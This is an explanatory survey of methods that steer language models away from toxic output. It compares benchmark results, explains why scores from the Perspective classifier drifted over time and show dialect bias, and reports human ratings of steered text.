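Steering can lower a small model's toxicity probability from more than half to a few percent, but it usually raises perplexity. The size of the drop depends as much on the test as on the method. Reaching a chosen level of offensiveness is harder than minimizing it, and nobody has yet done so precisely.

### The DExperts test of 2021

Liu and colleagues ran the comparison that many later studies copied. They took 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and had GPT-2 Large write 25 continuations of each, up to 20 tokens long. Perspective scored the toxicity, and the larger GPT-2 XL supplied the perplexity. (The PPLM figures come from only 1,000 of the prompts.)

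| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.520 | 25.5 |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 32.6 |
| Further training on clean web text | 0.360 | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.0 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.191 | 52.0 |
| DExperts | 0.128 | 32.4 |

DExperts beat GeDi on both toxicity and perplexity, so choosing between them involves no trade-off. PPLM raised perplexity by 28% and barely reduced toxicity. If every prompt were equally risky, DExperts' drop from 0.520 to 0.128 would mean the share of toxic continuations fell from about 2.9% to 0.5%.

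Most of the drop in toxicity comes from the contrast between the two guide models, the non-toxic expert and the anti-expert that is subtracted from it. When the expert wrote the continuations by itself, the toxicity probability was still 0.464 and perplexity rose to 40.6. The same pair also lowered the toxicity probability of a small GPT-3 from 0.515 to 0.111.

### The 2026 rerun

By 2026 these figures were out of date, if only because Perspective had changed. Saglam and Kalogerias therefore reran the older methods and rescored everything. They used a harder test, the 1,199 prompts labelled "challenging" in RealToxicityPrompts, with three continuations per prompt at a temperature of 0.1. The table gives their results for GPT-2 Large. DeStein and Toxification Reversal are activation steering methods.

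| Method | Toxicity probability | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.639 | 0.591 | 4.13 |
| DExperts | 0.562 | 0.527 | 4.18 |
| Toxification Reversal | 0.321 | 0.334 | 6.63 |
| GeDi | 0.250 | 0.297 | 7.46 |
| RAD, strength 50 | 0.120 | 0.209 | 5.50 |
| RAD, strength 75 | 0.066 | 0.159 | 6.25 |
| DeStein | 0.062 | 0.116 | 8.72 |
| RAD, strength 100 | 0.046 | 0.134 | 7.21 |
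| TIDE | 0.003 | 0.156 | 5.53 |

RAD beats GeDi on every measure at all three strengths. DExperts, which performed best in 2021, has little effect here, probably because of the low temperature. TIDE appears to be clearly the best, producing toxic text on only three or four of the 1,199 prompts.

But TIDE has an advantage that the other methods lack, because its search uses Perspective's scores and stops below 0.5, the same scorer and threshold used in the evaluation. Expected maximum toxicity rewards it less for getting below that threshold, and on that measure TIDE is about level with RAD at strength 75. TIDE still has lower perplexity, 5.53 against 6.25, so it leads on these figures, but by much less than 0.003 suggests.

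Saglam and Kalogerias checked this by scoring the same continuations with Detoxify, which the search had not used. They compared TIDE with RAD at whichever strength gave the closest perplexity. All the scores below are expected maximum toxicity.

| Model | RAD strength | Perspective: TIDE | Perspective: RAD | Detoxify: TIDE | Detoxify: RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 50 | 0.156 | 0.209 | 0.114 | 0.121 |
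| Llama 3.1-8B | 75 | 0.184 | 0.194 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 50 | 0.151 | 0.206 | 0.112 | 0.145 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10 | 0.144 | 0.275 | 0.091 | 0.237 |

TIDE stays ahead on all four models when Detoxify replaces Perspective as the scorer. On GPT-2, its lead over RAD shrinks from 25% to 6%, which suggests that most of that lead was specific to Perspective's scoring. The lead mostly holds on Gemma (27% to 23%), grows on Qwen, and is at most 5% on Llama with either scorer. Detoxify isn't neutral either. Its training data overlap with those of RAD's reward model, which may bias its scores somewhat in RAD's favor.

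### Results on Llama, Qwen and Gemma

On the newer models, Saglam and Kalogerias compared only RAD, TIDE and SASA, a method from *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (2024). SASA uses labeled examples to find a boundary between toxic and non-toxic text in the base model's internal representations, so it needs no separate guide model. At each step, it favors candidate tokens that would put the text further on the non-toxic side. The distance from the boundary is called the margin, and a strength β sets how strongly the margin affects the choice of token.

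Each cell gives the toxicity probability and then the perplexity, on the same hard prompts and at the same temperature of 0.1.

| Method | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.617 / 3.54 | 0.295 / 4.28 | 0.588 / 3.36 |
| SASA, strength 100 | 0.629 / 3.57 | 0.289 / 4.30 | 0.561 / 3.47 |
| RAD, strength 50 | 0.141 / 4.47 | 0.088 / 5.18 | 0.121 / 4.31 |
| RAD, strength 100 | 0.069 / 6.07 | 0.054 / 7.06 | 0.069 / 5.99 |
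| TIDE | 0.060 / 5.21 | 0.003 / 4.20 | 0.002 / 4.57 |

Unsteered Llama is about as easy to prompt into producing offensive text as GPT-2, although it is ten times larger and five years newer. These are pretrained models without safety training, and greater size alone evidently doesn't make a model's output less offensive. RAD's results are similar on all three models, which is good evidence that the method transfers between models.

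TIDE does worst on Llama, where it fails on 6% of the prompts, or about 70. Its search there takes 9 seconds on average but only 3.3 seconds for the median prompt, so a few slow prompts take up most of the time. Some of them probably reach the limit of ten rounds without success. On Qwen, TIDE removes nearly all the toxic text, and perplexity falls slightly.

### What changes the ranking

SASA fails in this table mostly because of the temperature. In the earlier soup example, "good" has a logit of 3 and "cold" a logit of 2. If steering halves that gap, the odds of "good" over "cold" at a temperature of 1 fall from 2.7:1 to 1.6:1, which readers would notice over many samples. At a temperature of 0.1, every gap is multiplied by ten, so the odds fall from 22,000:1 to about 150:1, and the model still writes "good" more than 99% of the time. At low temperature, steering noticeably changes the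 output only if it makes a different token the most likely. RAD at strength 50 can easily do that, but SASA's adjustments are usually too small.

DExperts may fail for a related reason. If the program applies the temperature before it cuts the unlikely tokens, usually only one token remains, so the experts can't change which token is picked.

Saglam and Kalogerias also ran two of the models at a temperature of 1, with 25 continuations per prompt.

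| Method | GPT-2 Large: toxicity probability | GPT-2 Large: perplexity | Qwen3-4B: toxicity probability | Qwen3-4B: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.991 | 7.66 | 0.637 | 7.59 |
| SASA, strength 100 | 0.443 | 13.57 | 0.595 | 6.90 |
| RAD, strength 100 | 0.226 | 12.22 | 0.492 | 7.06 |
| TIDE | 0.000 | 13.98 | 0.000 | 7.87 |

SASA now works on GPT-2, though less well than RAD. It still does little on Qwen, so temperature can't be the whole explanation. The ranking of SASA and RAD also depends on the measure. At strength 50 on GPT-2, SASA has a lower expected maximum toxicity than RAD (0.501 against 0.519) but a higher toxicity probability (0.576 against 0.485). TIDE reaches zero on both models, but only by averaging eight continuations for each score, or 72 continuations per round.

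The ranking of two methods can reverse with prompt difficulty. On the hard prompts, GeDi left GPT-2 less toxic than Toxification Reversal did but with higher perplexity. On sentence openings from Wikipedia, GeDi had the higher toxicity probability (0.006 versus 0.002) but the lower perplexity (4.89 versus 7.62). Without steering, the figures were 0.014 and 4.80. Unlike activation steering, GeDi barely changes clearly harmless text. The Wikipedia figures are therefore more relevant to a developer whose users mostly write ordinary prompts, even though the toxicity scores are so low that the differences look small.

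The number of continuations can also change which method looks better. Suppose method A produces toxic text 2% of the time on every prompt, while method B does so half the time on one prompt in ten and never on the rest. With three continuations per prompt, the toxicity probability is 6% for A and 9% for B, so A looks better. With 25 continuations, it is 40% for A and 10% for B. As the number of continuations grows, the measure depends less on how often a model is toxic and more on how many prompts can make it toxic at all.

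The length of a continuation affects its perplexity more than its toxicity. In experiments with LTLA, Yidou-Weng and colleagues had GPT-2 Large write both short continuations and 1,000-token ones.

| Length | Expected maximum toxicity, unsteered | With LTLA | Perplexity, unsteered | With LTLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.385 | 0.152 | 25.6 | 29.8 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.369 | 0.156 | 13.7 | 13.7 |

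The 17% rise in perplexity disappears in the long texts. One likely reason is that a prompt makes offensive words more likely mainly at the start, so most of a long text needs no steering, and perplexity is averaged over the whole text. Oddly, unsteered GPT-2 isn't more toxic over 1,000 tokens, even though it has many more chances to write something toxic. Perhaps one toxic sentence counts for less when the classifier scores the whole text at once.

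### Why figures from different studies can't be compared

For unsteered GPT-2 Large alone, the studies above report toxicity probabilities of 0.254, 0.520, 0.639 and 0.991. Perplexity also varies widely, even when GPT-2 XL is used to score the text in both cases: Liu and colleagues got 25.5, and Saglam and Kalogerias got 4.1.

It is easy to go wrong by copying older results into a new table. Yidou-Weng and colleagues measured unsteered GPT-2 again and got 0.254, but for several rival methods they reprinted the 2021 figures. In the resulting table PPLM, at 0.518, seems to double the model's toxicity, and further training on clean text seems to make it worse as well. In 2021 both had scored below the unsteered model. GPT-2's perplexity is almost the same in the two studies, so its writing probably hadn't changed much, but Perspective had. (The main results table also prints the toxicity probability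 under the heading of average toxicity, which invites more mistakes.)

Dividing each result by its own baseline makes the comparison somewhat fairer. LTLA lowered the toxicity probability from 0.254 to 0.015, about 17-fold, and DExperts lowered it from 0.520 to 0.128, about fourfold. LTLA still does better, but by a factor of about four rather than the eight implied by the reprinted figures. These ratios are only a rough guide, because a change in the classifier may not affect steered and unsteered text equally.

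Many recent studies don't use Perspective at all, or not alone:

- *PG-CE* (2025) uses a stand-in trained to imitate Perspective, with an accuracy of about 95%. That is fine for telling a very toxic model from a clean one. When two methods both produce toxic text around 1% of the time, though, the stand-in's errors could outnumber the cases it is supposed to count.
- *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) reports a threefold reduction in worst-case toxicity on toxic prompts, but the same RoBERTa classifier both steered the text and graded it.
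- *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* (2025) also steers with a RoBERTa classifier but reports Perspective scores next to the classifier's own, which is better practice.
- *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) counts toxic continuations with a RoBERTa classifier and measures perplexity with Mistral 7B. For each method, it reports the largest drop in toxicity that keeps perplexity within an acceptable margin. Rival methods typically achieve an eight- to tenfold reduction by this standard, and the new one does better.

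A single study can compare methods more fairly by running each one at many steering strengths, plotting toxicity against perplexity and comparing the curves. Testing each method at one setting proves little because, as *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) points out, results depend on the strength. If one method's curve has lower perplexity at every level of toxicity, that method is better whatever strength a developer prefers.

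*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* steers selectively, adjusting its strength to the context. At any given toxicity, this gave lower perplexity and better scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, than steering everything equally. *GAPS* (2026) adds gates for individual dimensions of the hidden states to selective steering. On Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models, the gates lowered perplexity or left it unchanged at every level of toxicity. They also preserved much more of Gemma's MMLU score, but made little difference to Qwen's.

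### Aiming for a chosen level

So far the aim has been as little offense as possible. A writer of crime dialogue might want a moderate amount, and people differ in what they tolerate. (Diaconescu and colleagues found that seven methods brought toxicity 28 to 47% closer to user-specific targets.)

Guidance strength is a poor way to set a precise level of offensiveness. With RAD at strength 50, Llama's continuations had an average toxicity of 0.186 on the hard prompts, 0.107 on questions designed to provoke harmful answers and 0.023 on Wikipedia openings. A strength chosen to give an average of 0.2 on one set of prompts would give a different average on another.

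An alternative is to measure the toxicity of the text so far, then push it up or down toward a target. Trusca and Allein (2025) used this method in *Mimicking How Humans Interpret Out-of-Context Sentences Through Controlled Toxicity Decoding* for models that rephrase ambiguous Reddit sentences as different readers might understand them. If the text so far is less toxic than the target, the program adds λ × (the token's toxicity) to each token's log-probability. If it is more toxic, the program subtracts the same amount.

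In one example with a target of 0.2, the two results scored 0.17 and 0.21, but the broader evidence for accurate control is weak. Trusca and Allein measured the rank correlation between the toxicity of the generated versions and that of versions written by people. It was 0.38 to 0.43 without control and 0.43 to 0.46 with it, and it varied so much between runs that the difference could be chance.

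The weakness may come from how λ is set. The full method uses λ = 1 / (100 × target), which gives 0.05 for a target of 0.2. At that value, the odds of the most toxic token against a harmless one change by at most 5%. The thermostat may therefore have contributed little to the close match in the example.

Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, offer a guarantee, though it applies to the model's hidden states and not to its text. The user chooses a range of allowed toxicity. At each of the model's middle and later layers, a probe computes W · x, where x is the hidden state and W a list of learned weights. The sigmoid function turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. If the score is within the range, nothing happens. If it is too high, the program adds the smallest change that brings it down to the upper limit:

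change = (L − W · x) / ‖W‖² × W

L is the value of W · x at which the score equals the limit. Suppose W = (3, 4) and x = (2, −1). Then W · x = 2, and the sigmoid converts this to a score of 0.88. If the limit is 0.5, L is 0, and the change is −2/25 × (3, 4) = (−0.24, −0.32). The new hidden state is (1.76, −1.32), for which W · x = 0 and the score is 0.5. If a score is too low, the same formula with the lower limit raises it.

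Cheng and Amo Alonso tested Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral models with narrow target ranges for the probes' scores, each 0.02 wide and set from 0.01 to 0.99. The scores landed in the chosen range every time. A lower setting reliably led to fewer toxic texts, but the share of toxic texts didn't match the setting, and even the extreme settings didn't bring it to 0 or 100%. Control was also weaker when the prompt already had the unwanted quality. The same method could switch a model from English to Spanish almost perfectly, so toxicity seems harder to control. A probe can detect toxicity in a hidden state with about 90% accuracy, but moving the state along the probe's direction doesn't change everything that makes the text toxic.

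Even this measures how often the text is toxic, not how toxic each text is. A setting of 0.3 doesn't produce texts that score 0.3. Cheng and Amo Alonso accept that no one can guarantee an exact score, because the classifier is uncertain.

Asking for a level may not work either. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) tested a simpler request, for either toxic or non-toxic text. With a prompt alone, the model produced toxic text in 0.5% of the cases that called for it. Adjusting the logits with word statistics from each class raised that share, and nearly all of the resulting toxic texts were in cases that called for them.

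## Can the classifier still be trusted to judge text that was steered to please it?

The classifier can be only partly trusted. Its average score is a fair guide to whether steering worked, because human ratings fall along with it when steering makes a model less offensive. Its scores for individual texts are less reliable. After strong steering, most texts that still get a high score are harmless, and many of them just mention a minority group. The same errors make steered models worse at handling text about minorities and text in African-American English. Perspective, which supplied most of the figures so far, has the further problem that Jigsaw kept changing it, often without telling users.

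### Human ratings and classifier scores in 2021

The main evidence comes from *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, a 2021 study by Johannes Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4 and tried three ways of making it less toxic:

- They filtered the training data, removing documents that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. This left 85%, 57% and 22% of the collection.
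- They filtered the output. The model wrote up to four drafts, and a classifier trained on Civil Comments chose among them.
- They steered the model with PPLM.

| Treatment | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Training data filtered at 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Output filter | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| PPLM | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| All three | 0.08 | 0.01 |

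To check these Perspective scores, Welbl and colleagues gave human raters 300 continuations from each setting. At least three raters, from a pool of 49, judged whether each continuation added to the toxicity of the prompt. High-scoring texts had become rare, so the researchers included extra ones and weighted the ratings to correct for the additions. Agreement between raters was only fair, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

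Across the methods, settings with lower average Perspective scores also had lower average human toxicity ratings, with few exceptions, so the reduction in toxicity was real.

The agreement broke down for texts with a Perspective score above 0.75, where raters found far fewer texts toxic than the scores implied. The gap widened as the researchers filtered more strongly or combined methods. After the strongest treatments, most of the high-scoring texts were harmless, including a review of a Belgian-style ale (0.90), an advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons (0.95) and a description of a music app called Idiot B+ (0.81).

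The rank correlation between human ratings and Perspective scores fell from 0.49 for the untreated model to 0.30 with the most heavily filtered training data, and to 0.17 with the output filter added. But it rose to 0.59 with PPLM alone and was back at 0.49 with all three methods, so steering doesn't always weaken the correlation. The evidence is also most limited for the strongest steering, because the researchers found only three texts for the highest score band when they combined all three methods.

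### Why the remaining flags are mostly false alarms

A classifier's flags can become less trustworthy even if its error rates stay the same, because steering makes offensive texts rarer. Suppose a model writes 10,000 texts, 500 of them offensive, and the classifier flags 80% of the offensive texts and 1% of the harmless ones. That makes 400 correct flags and 95 false alarms, so 81% of the flags are right. Now suppose steering leaves only 10 offensive texts among the 10,000. With the same error rates, the classifier flags 8 of them and about 100 harmless ones, so only 7% of its flags are right.

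The false alarms disproportionately involve texts that contain certain words. Among the untreated model's flagged outputs (those that scored above 0.5), 4.1% contained the word "gay", compared with 0.7% of all its outputs. Among the flagged outputs of the model with the most heavily filtered training data, 30.2% did. The odds that a flagged text contained the word thus rose tenfold, so filtering reduced flagged texts without "gay" by a factor ten times as large as it did flagged texts with it. For "muslim", the share of flagged outputs rose from 3.9% to 11.7%.

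One of the researchers read 50 of the flagged continuations and judged 34% to be toxic, 32% to be false alarms and 34% to be unclear.

False alarms make a steered model look worse than it is, but selection can also make it look better. Suppose the classifier's score is a text's true offensiveness plus a random error, and a program keeps the draft with the lowest score. That draft is probably milder than average, but it probably also has an error in its favor. If offensiveness and error are independent and both follow a bell curve, then

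real share of the improvement = V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of true offensiveness among the drafts and E is the variance of the errors. If the two are equal, half of the apparent improvement is real.

Grading with a second classifier solves this only if the two classifiers' errors are unrelated. The DeepMind team's filtering classifier and Perspective were both trained on comments labeled under Jigsaw's scheme, so they probably share some mistakes. Even an imperfect second classifier can help, though. For example, TIDE's lead over RAD on GPT-2 shrank when Detoxify was used for grading.

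### Whose language is lost

If a classifier wrongly associates a group's language with offense, steering suppresses that language. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons why classifiers learn such associations. Many toxic comments attack minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear more often in toxic training examples than in ordinary text. Also, crowd workers who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse. In the DeepMind study, Perspective scored 27.9% of tweets in African-American English above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of tweets in white-aligned English.

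Welbl and colleagues tested for the effect on the language model by measuring its loss on Wikipedia sentences. The untreated model predicted text about female and male actors about equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering the training data raised the loss more for women than for men, and more for minority ethnic groups than for European Americans. The loss rose most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the untreated model had predicted better than text about European Americans (3.46 against 3.68), so filtering created a weakness that the model didn't have before.

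For output filters, they calculated the most that the loss could have risen:

| Text about | Best of four drafts | Rejecting nearly all drafts that score above 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Male actors | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Female actors | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| European Americans | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Asian Americans | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| African Americans | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Hispanic Americans | 0.12 | 0.30 |

These differences are small, but that is little comfort, since even a filter that rejects every text about actresses barely raises the average loss.

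African-American English makes up only 0.07% of the documents in C4. The untreated model already had a loss of 5.53 on tweets in the dialect, compared with 4.77 on white-aligned tweets, which means roughly twice the perplexity. Filtering the training data widened this gap.

Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern with a 345-million-parameter GPT-2. They used pairs of tweets with the same meaning in the two dialects, and non-toxic tweets that mention a minority identity. The table shows perplexity, with the increase over the unsteered model in parentheses.

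| Method | Toxic, white-aligned | Non-toxic, white-aligned | Non-toxic, African-American English | Non-toxic, minority mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 70 | 62 | 193 | 129 |
| Further training on non-toxic comments | 222 (3.2×) | 156 (2.5×) | 540 (2.8×) | 425 (3.3×) |
| PPLM | 160 (2.3×) | 133 (2.1×) | 425 (2.2×) | 555 (4.3×) |
| GeDi, strength 0.3 | 202 (2.9×) | 95 (1.5×) | 328 (1.7×) | 384 (3.0×) |

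All three methods raised perplexity on harmless tweets that mention minorities by at least as large a factor as on toxic tweets, and PPLM raised it by nearly twice as large a factor. The evidence on dialect is weaker, because the relative increases in the two dialects are similar. Perplexity rose by many more points on African-American English, but it also started three times as high.

Without GeDi steering, perplexity was 3.1 times as high on African-American English as on white-aligned English. As Xu and colleagues increased the steering strength, the ratio grew to 11, then 26, then 385 at the strongest setting they tried.

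Crowd workers also compared steered and unsteered continuations of 50 tweets in each dialect. The steered text was less toxic but mostly worse in other ways, and quality fell more after prompts in African-American English. Workers preferred GeDi's text for staying on topic half as often after these prompts as after white-aligned ones. One prompt described confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman, and GeDi's continuation was "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

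A biased classifier also distorts measurements of the toxicity that remains after steering. When the DeepMind researchers used tweets as prompts, the toxicity probability measured by the classifier was 0.72 after African-American English and 0.59 after white-aligned English. With the most heavily filtered training data, it was 0.22 and 0.14, so the model was much less toxic but still seemed to treat the dialects differently. Human raters found no such gap, with average toxicity ratings of 0.11 and 0.10 for the untreated model and 0.02 and 0.04 for the filtered one.

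This comparison is only suggestive. Each human average comes from only 100 continuations, and the standard errors are large enough that a true gap of up to about 0.1 in the untreated model could go undetected. The measures also differ, since toxicity probability depends on the worst of 25 continuations and the human figure is an average over single ones.

### Would a less biased classifier help?

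Welbl and colleagues argue that the trade-off may be avoidable if researchers can build less biased classifiers. This is plausible because the damage comes from the classifier's mistakes, not from reducing offense itself. Xu and colleagues were less hopeful and described the debiasing methods of 2021 as far from perfect.

Later results are mixed. *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (2025) tested adversarial training, in which a second network learns to predict a text's dialect from the classifier's internal numbers and the classifier learns to make this harder. Adversarial training and a related technique had an effect in only some of the models. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports more success with fine-tuning for counterfactual fairness, which trains a model to respond alike to texts that differ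 only in dialect. But its models rated people's traits from their tweets, not how offensive the tweets were.

Neither study then steers a language model with the improved classifier and measures which topics and dialects the model loses. That experiment would directly test the DeepMind team's reply.

Using an ordinary classifier more sparingly might also help. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied seven filters to about half a million web pages and counted the mentions of real people that each removed. The word list used to clean C4 removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. A classifier trained on Jigsaw data removed 0.9% and 0.3%. Perspective, with a threshold of 0.8, removed 0.13% and 0.11%, a difference of about four mentions of women per 100,000 pages.

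The DeepMind study filtered text at thresholds of 0.05 to 0.2, far below the 0.7 to 0.9 advisable for moderating comments. The classifier is often unsure at such low scores, and Jigsaw's work on reducing bias focused on higher scores. Some of the damage in 2021 may therefore come from how the researchers used Perspective. But a threshold of 0.8 removes so little text that it probably does little to make a model less toxic. Counting famous names also doesn't measure effects on dialect.

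In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, deleting toxic sentences from the training data reduced social bias. This is compatible with the earlier findings, despite the apparent conflict, because a model can repeat fewer stereotypes about a group and still be worse at writing about that group or in its dialect.

The problem persists with newer models. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that filters still remove a disproportionate amount of African-American English, which accounts for only 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training sets. It also cites a study that found reward models, the classifiers many developers use to train chatbots, were on average 4% less accurate on text in the dialect.

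It isn't clear what an unbiased score would be for reclaimed slurs. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) finds that automated moderation doesn't capture how much attitudes to these words vary within the communities that use them.

### Perspective kept changing

A biased classifier can still show whether a method has improved, as long as the classifier stays the same. But Jigsaw retrained Perspective without version numbers, and researchers couldn't go back to an earlier model.

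*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* measured the effect by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. The number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper gives 49%). Of the 25,000 full sentences that had scored 0.75 or more in 2020, only about 5,000 still did.

Many of the changes were improvements. The score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 in 2020 to 0.11, and the score for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01. Scores rose for some prompts with obscure obscenities. The newer classifier was probably better, but its scores weren't comparable with the old ones.

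Rescoring the same text even a few months later could change the results. HELM, a Stanford benchmark that compares many language models, had been public for about six months when the researchers rescored its results for 37 models. The measured share of toxic outputs changed for 13 of them, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd place. For UDDIA, a steering method published shortly before the study, expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.332 to 0.236 on the same text.

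Many studies rescored their models' outputs but still sorted the prompts into toxic and non-toxic by their 2020 scores. Thousands of prompts in the toxic group were harmless by the newer standard, so models tested on that group looked better than they should have.

### Why GPT-2 Large scores 0.527 in one table and 0.385 in another

The change in Perspective explains the best-known discrepancy in this research. Unsteered GPT-2 Large has an expected maximum toxicity of 0.527 in the 2021 DExperts paper and 0.385 in the 2025 TRACE paper by Weng and colleagues, although both studies used 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts with 25 continuations per prompt.

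*Goodtriever* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) steers a model by looking up similar toxic and non-toxic comments. To judge the method fairly, the researchers also rescored old continuations from several rival methods.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity: 2021 | 2023 | Toxicity probability: 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, no steering | 0.527 | 0.39 | 0.520 | 0.25 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.38 | 0.518 | 0.24 |
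| Further training on clean web text | 0.428 | 0.27 | 0.360 | 0.09 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.24 | 0.217 | 0.06 |

The text in the PPLM row is identical, but its expected maximum toxicity fell by 0.14 when the newer version of Perspective scored it. GPT-2's figure fell by the same amount between the DExperts and TRACE papers, so the change in Perspective probably explains all or nearly all of that drop.

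The TRACE table nevertheless lists a new score for GPT-2 alongside old scores for other methods. Yidou-Weng and colleagues later published the same mix of new and old scores for LTLA.

Dividing each old result by its own baseline doesn't make old and new results comparable, because the new classifier didn't lower all scores by the same proportion. Further training on clean text cut the toxicity probability by 31% according to the 2021 scores, but by 64% according to the 2023 scores for the same outputs.

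This also changes the ranking of recent methods. Pozzobon and colleagues reran DExperts and got a toxicity probability of 0.02 with a perplexity of 27. LTLA, tested later on a GPT-2 with almost the same baseline scores, reached 0.015 with a perplexity of 30. Its apparent fourfold lead, calculated from the 2021 figures, almost disappears. LTLA still has a lower expected maximum toxicity, at 0.152 against 0.21, but it learned its word weights from texts scored by Perspective, which gives it an advantage when Perspective also scores the output.

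### One classifier as target and judge

LTLA is one case of a wider problem. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 83 compared it with other systems, 50 used it to study online discussion, 29 used it to filter training data, 61 used it to evaluate language models, and 18 were critiques.

Errors become hard to notice when the same classifier does several of these jobs. If Perspective wrongly flags harmless text about gay people, filtering with it removes such text from the training data. The resulting model then writes less about gay people and so gets a better Perspective score. DExperts, which Hartmann and colleagues also cite as a case of this circularity, doesn't quite fit because its two guide models learned from human ratings. TIDE fits better because its search and its main results both rely on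 Perspective.

They also report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation doesn't mention. This may explain why unsteered GPT-2 seemed no more toxic over 1,000 tokens than in short continuations in the LTLA experiments. A text of 1,000 tokens usually runs to more than 4,000 characters, so Perspective may have left most of it unscored.

Nor can a score safely be read as the share of readers who would object. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw adjusted the scores using a set of comments that was half toxic and half non-toxic. If so, Bayes' rule gives the correction for text in which a share π is toxic:

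true odds = [score / (1 − score)] × [π / (1 − π)]

In the balanced set, a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance that the text is toxic. Where one text in ten is toxic, the same score means a 31% chance, and if steering reduces the share to one in a hundred, the chance is 4%. These figures assume that toxic and harmless texts each keep their usual range of scores. As steering succeeds, a text that scores above a fixed threshold is therefore less likely to be toxic.

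The position paper *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* concedes that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, and less open competitors may be worse.

### What replaces Perspective

Jigsaw will shut down Perspective API on 31 December 2026. According to the closure notice, AI has advanced and demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen. The notice offers no help with moving to another service. The standard advice for comparing old and new results has been to rescore all the text at the same time, which will be impossible with Perspective after the closure.

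To preserve some of the record, Hartmann and colleagues released its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. They published identifiers with the scores, but users must get the texts from the original collections. Researchers can compare other classifiers against these fixed scores, but they can't use the release to score a new model's output.

Two of the main alternatives, Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, are language models that check a text against a written policy.

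| Alternative | Main advantage | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Researchers can keep a fixed copy | Learned Jigsaw's definition of toxicity; tends to score swearing as toxic whatever the tone; covers 7 languages, compared with Perspective's 18 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Free and easy to use | Fixed categories; OpenAI can change the model behind the same name |
| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | Users can define what counts as offensive | Results depend on the wording of the policy, and researchers seldom record its versions |

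For new evaluations, they recommend human ratings where possible, or a calibrated classifier with downloadable weights alongside them. However, in the DeepMind study's survey of its raters, 62% said that the work affected their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic text.

Many researchers now ask a general-purpose language model to judge the text instead. Weng and colleagues had GPT-4 rate text from Gemma 2B, and the average non-toxicity rating rose from 4.39 without steering to 4.69 with TRACE, in line with Perspective's scores.

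Agreement on averages can hide disagreement about particular kinds of text, as it did with Perspective. In *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (Park, 2026), 31 people compared two rewrites of each of 60 offensive texts. One rewrite changed only the marked offensive phrases, and the other could change the whole sentence. For milder texts, people preferred the freer rewrite in 26 cases and the narrower one in one. For stronger texts, they were almost evenly split, 13 to 14. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also preferred the freer rewrites overall, but their preferences were nearly the same for mild and strong texts.

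Language models used as judges also have their own dialect bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, the models attributed more negative traits to the writers of tweets in African-American English than to the writers of equivalent tweets in standard English. The bias was stronger when the models saw both tweets together, which is a common setup for language model judges.

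## What do human judges say about text steered away from offense?

Human judges usually find steered text less offensive than unsteered text and about as fluent. Most of the evidence comes from seven studies published between 2019 and 2023. Their samples were too small to rule out a modest loss of fluency, and the human ratings often show a smaller drop in offensiveness than the automatic scores do. Some of that difference is explained by what the raters were asked.

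### Ratings on a scale

To evaluate PPLM, Dathathri and colleagues had annotators rate the fluency of GPT-2's text from 1 ("not fluent at all") to 5 ("very fluent") and averaged three ratings per text. They collected these ratings for topic and sentiment steering but not for detoxification, so the ratings are only indirect evidence of its effect on fluency.

| Method | Topic: fluency | Topic: perplexity | Sentiment: fluency | Sentiment: perplexity |
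|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.60 | 39.9 | 3.54 | 42.1 |
| PPLM | 3.39 | 43.6 | 2.79 | 41.8 |
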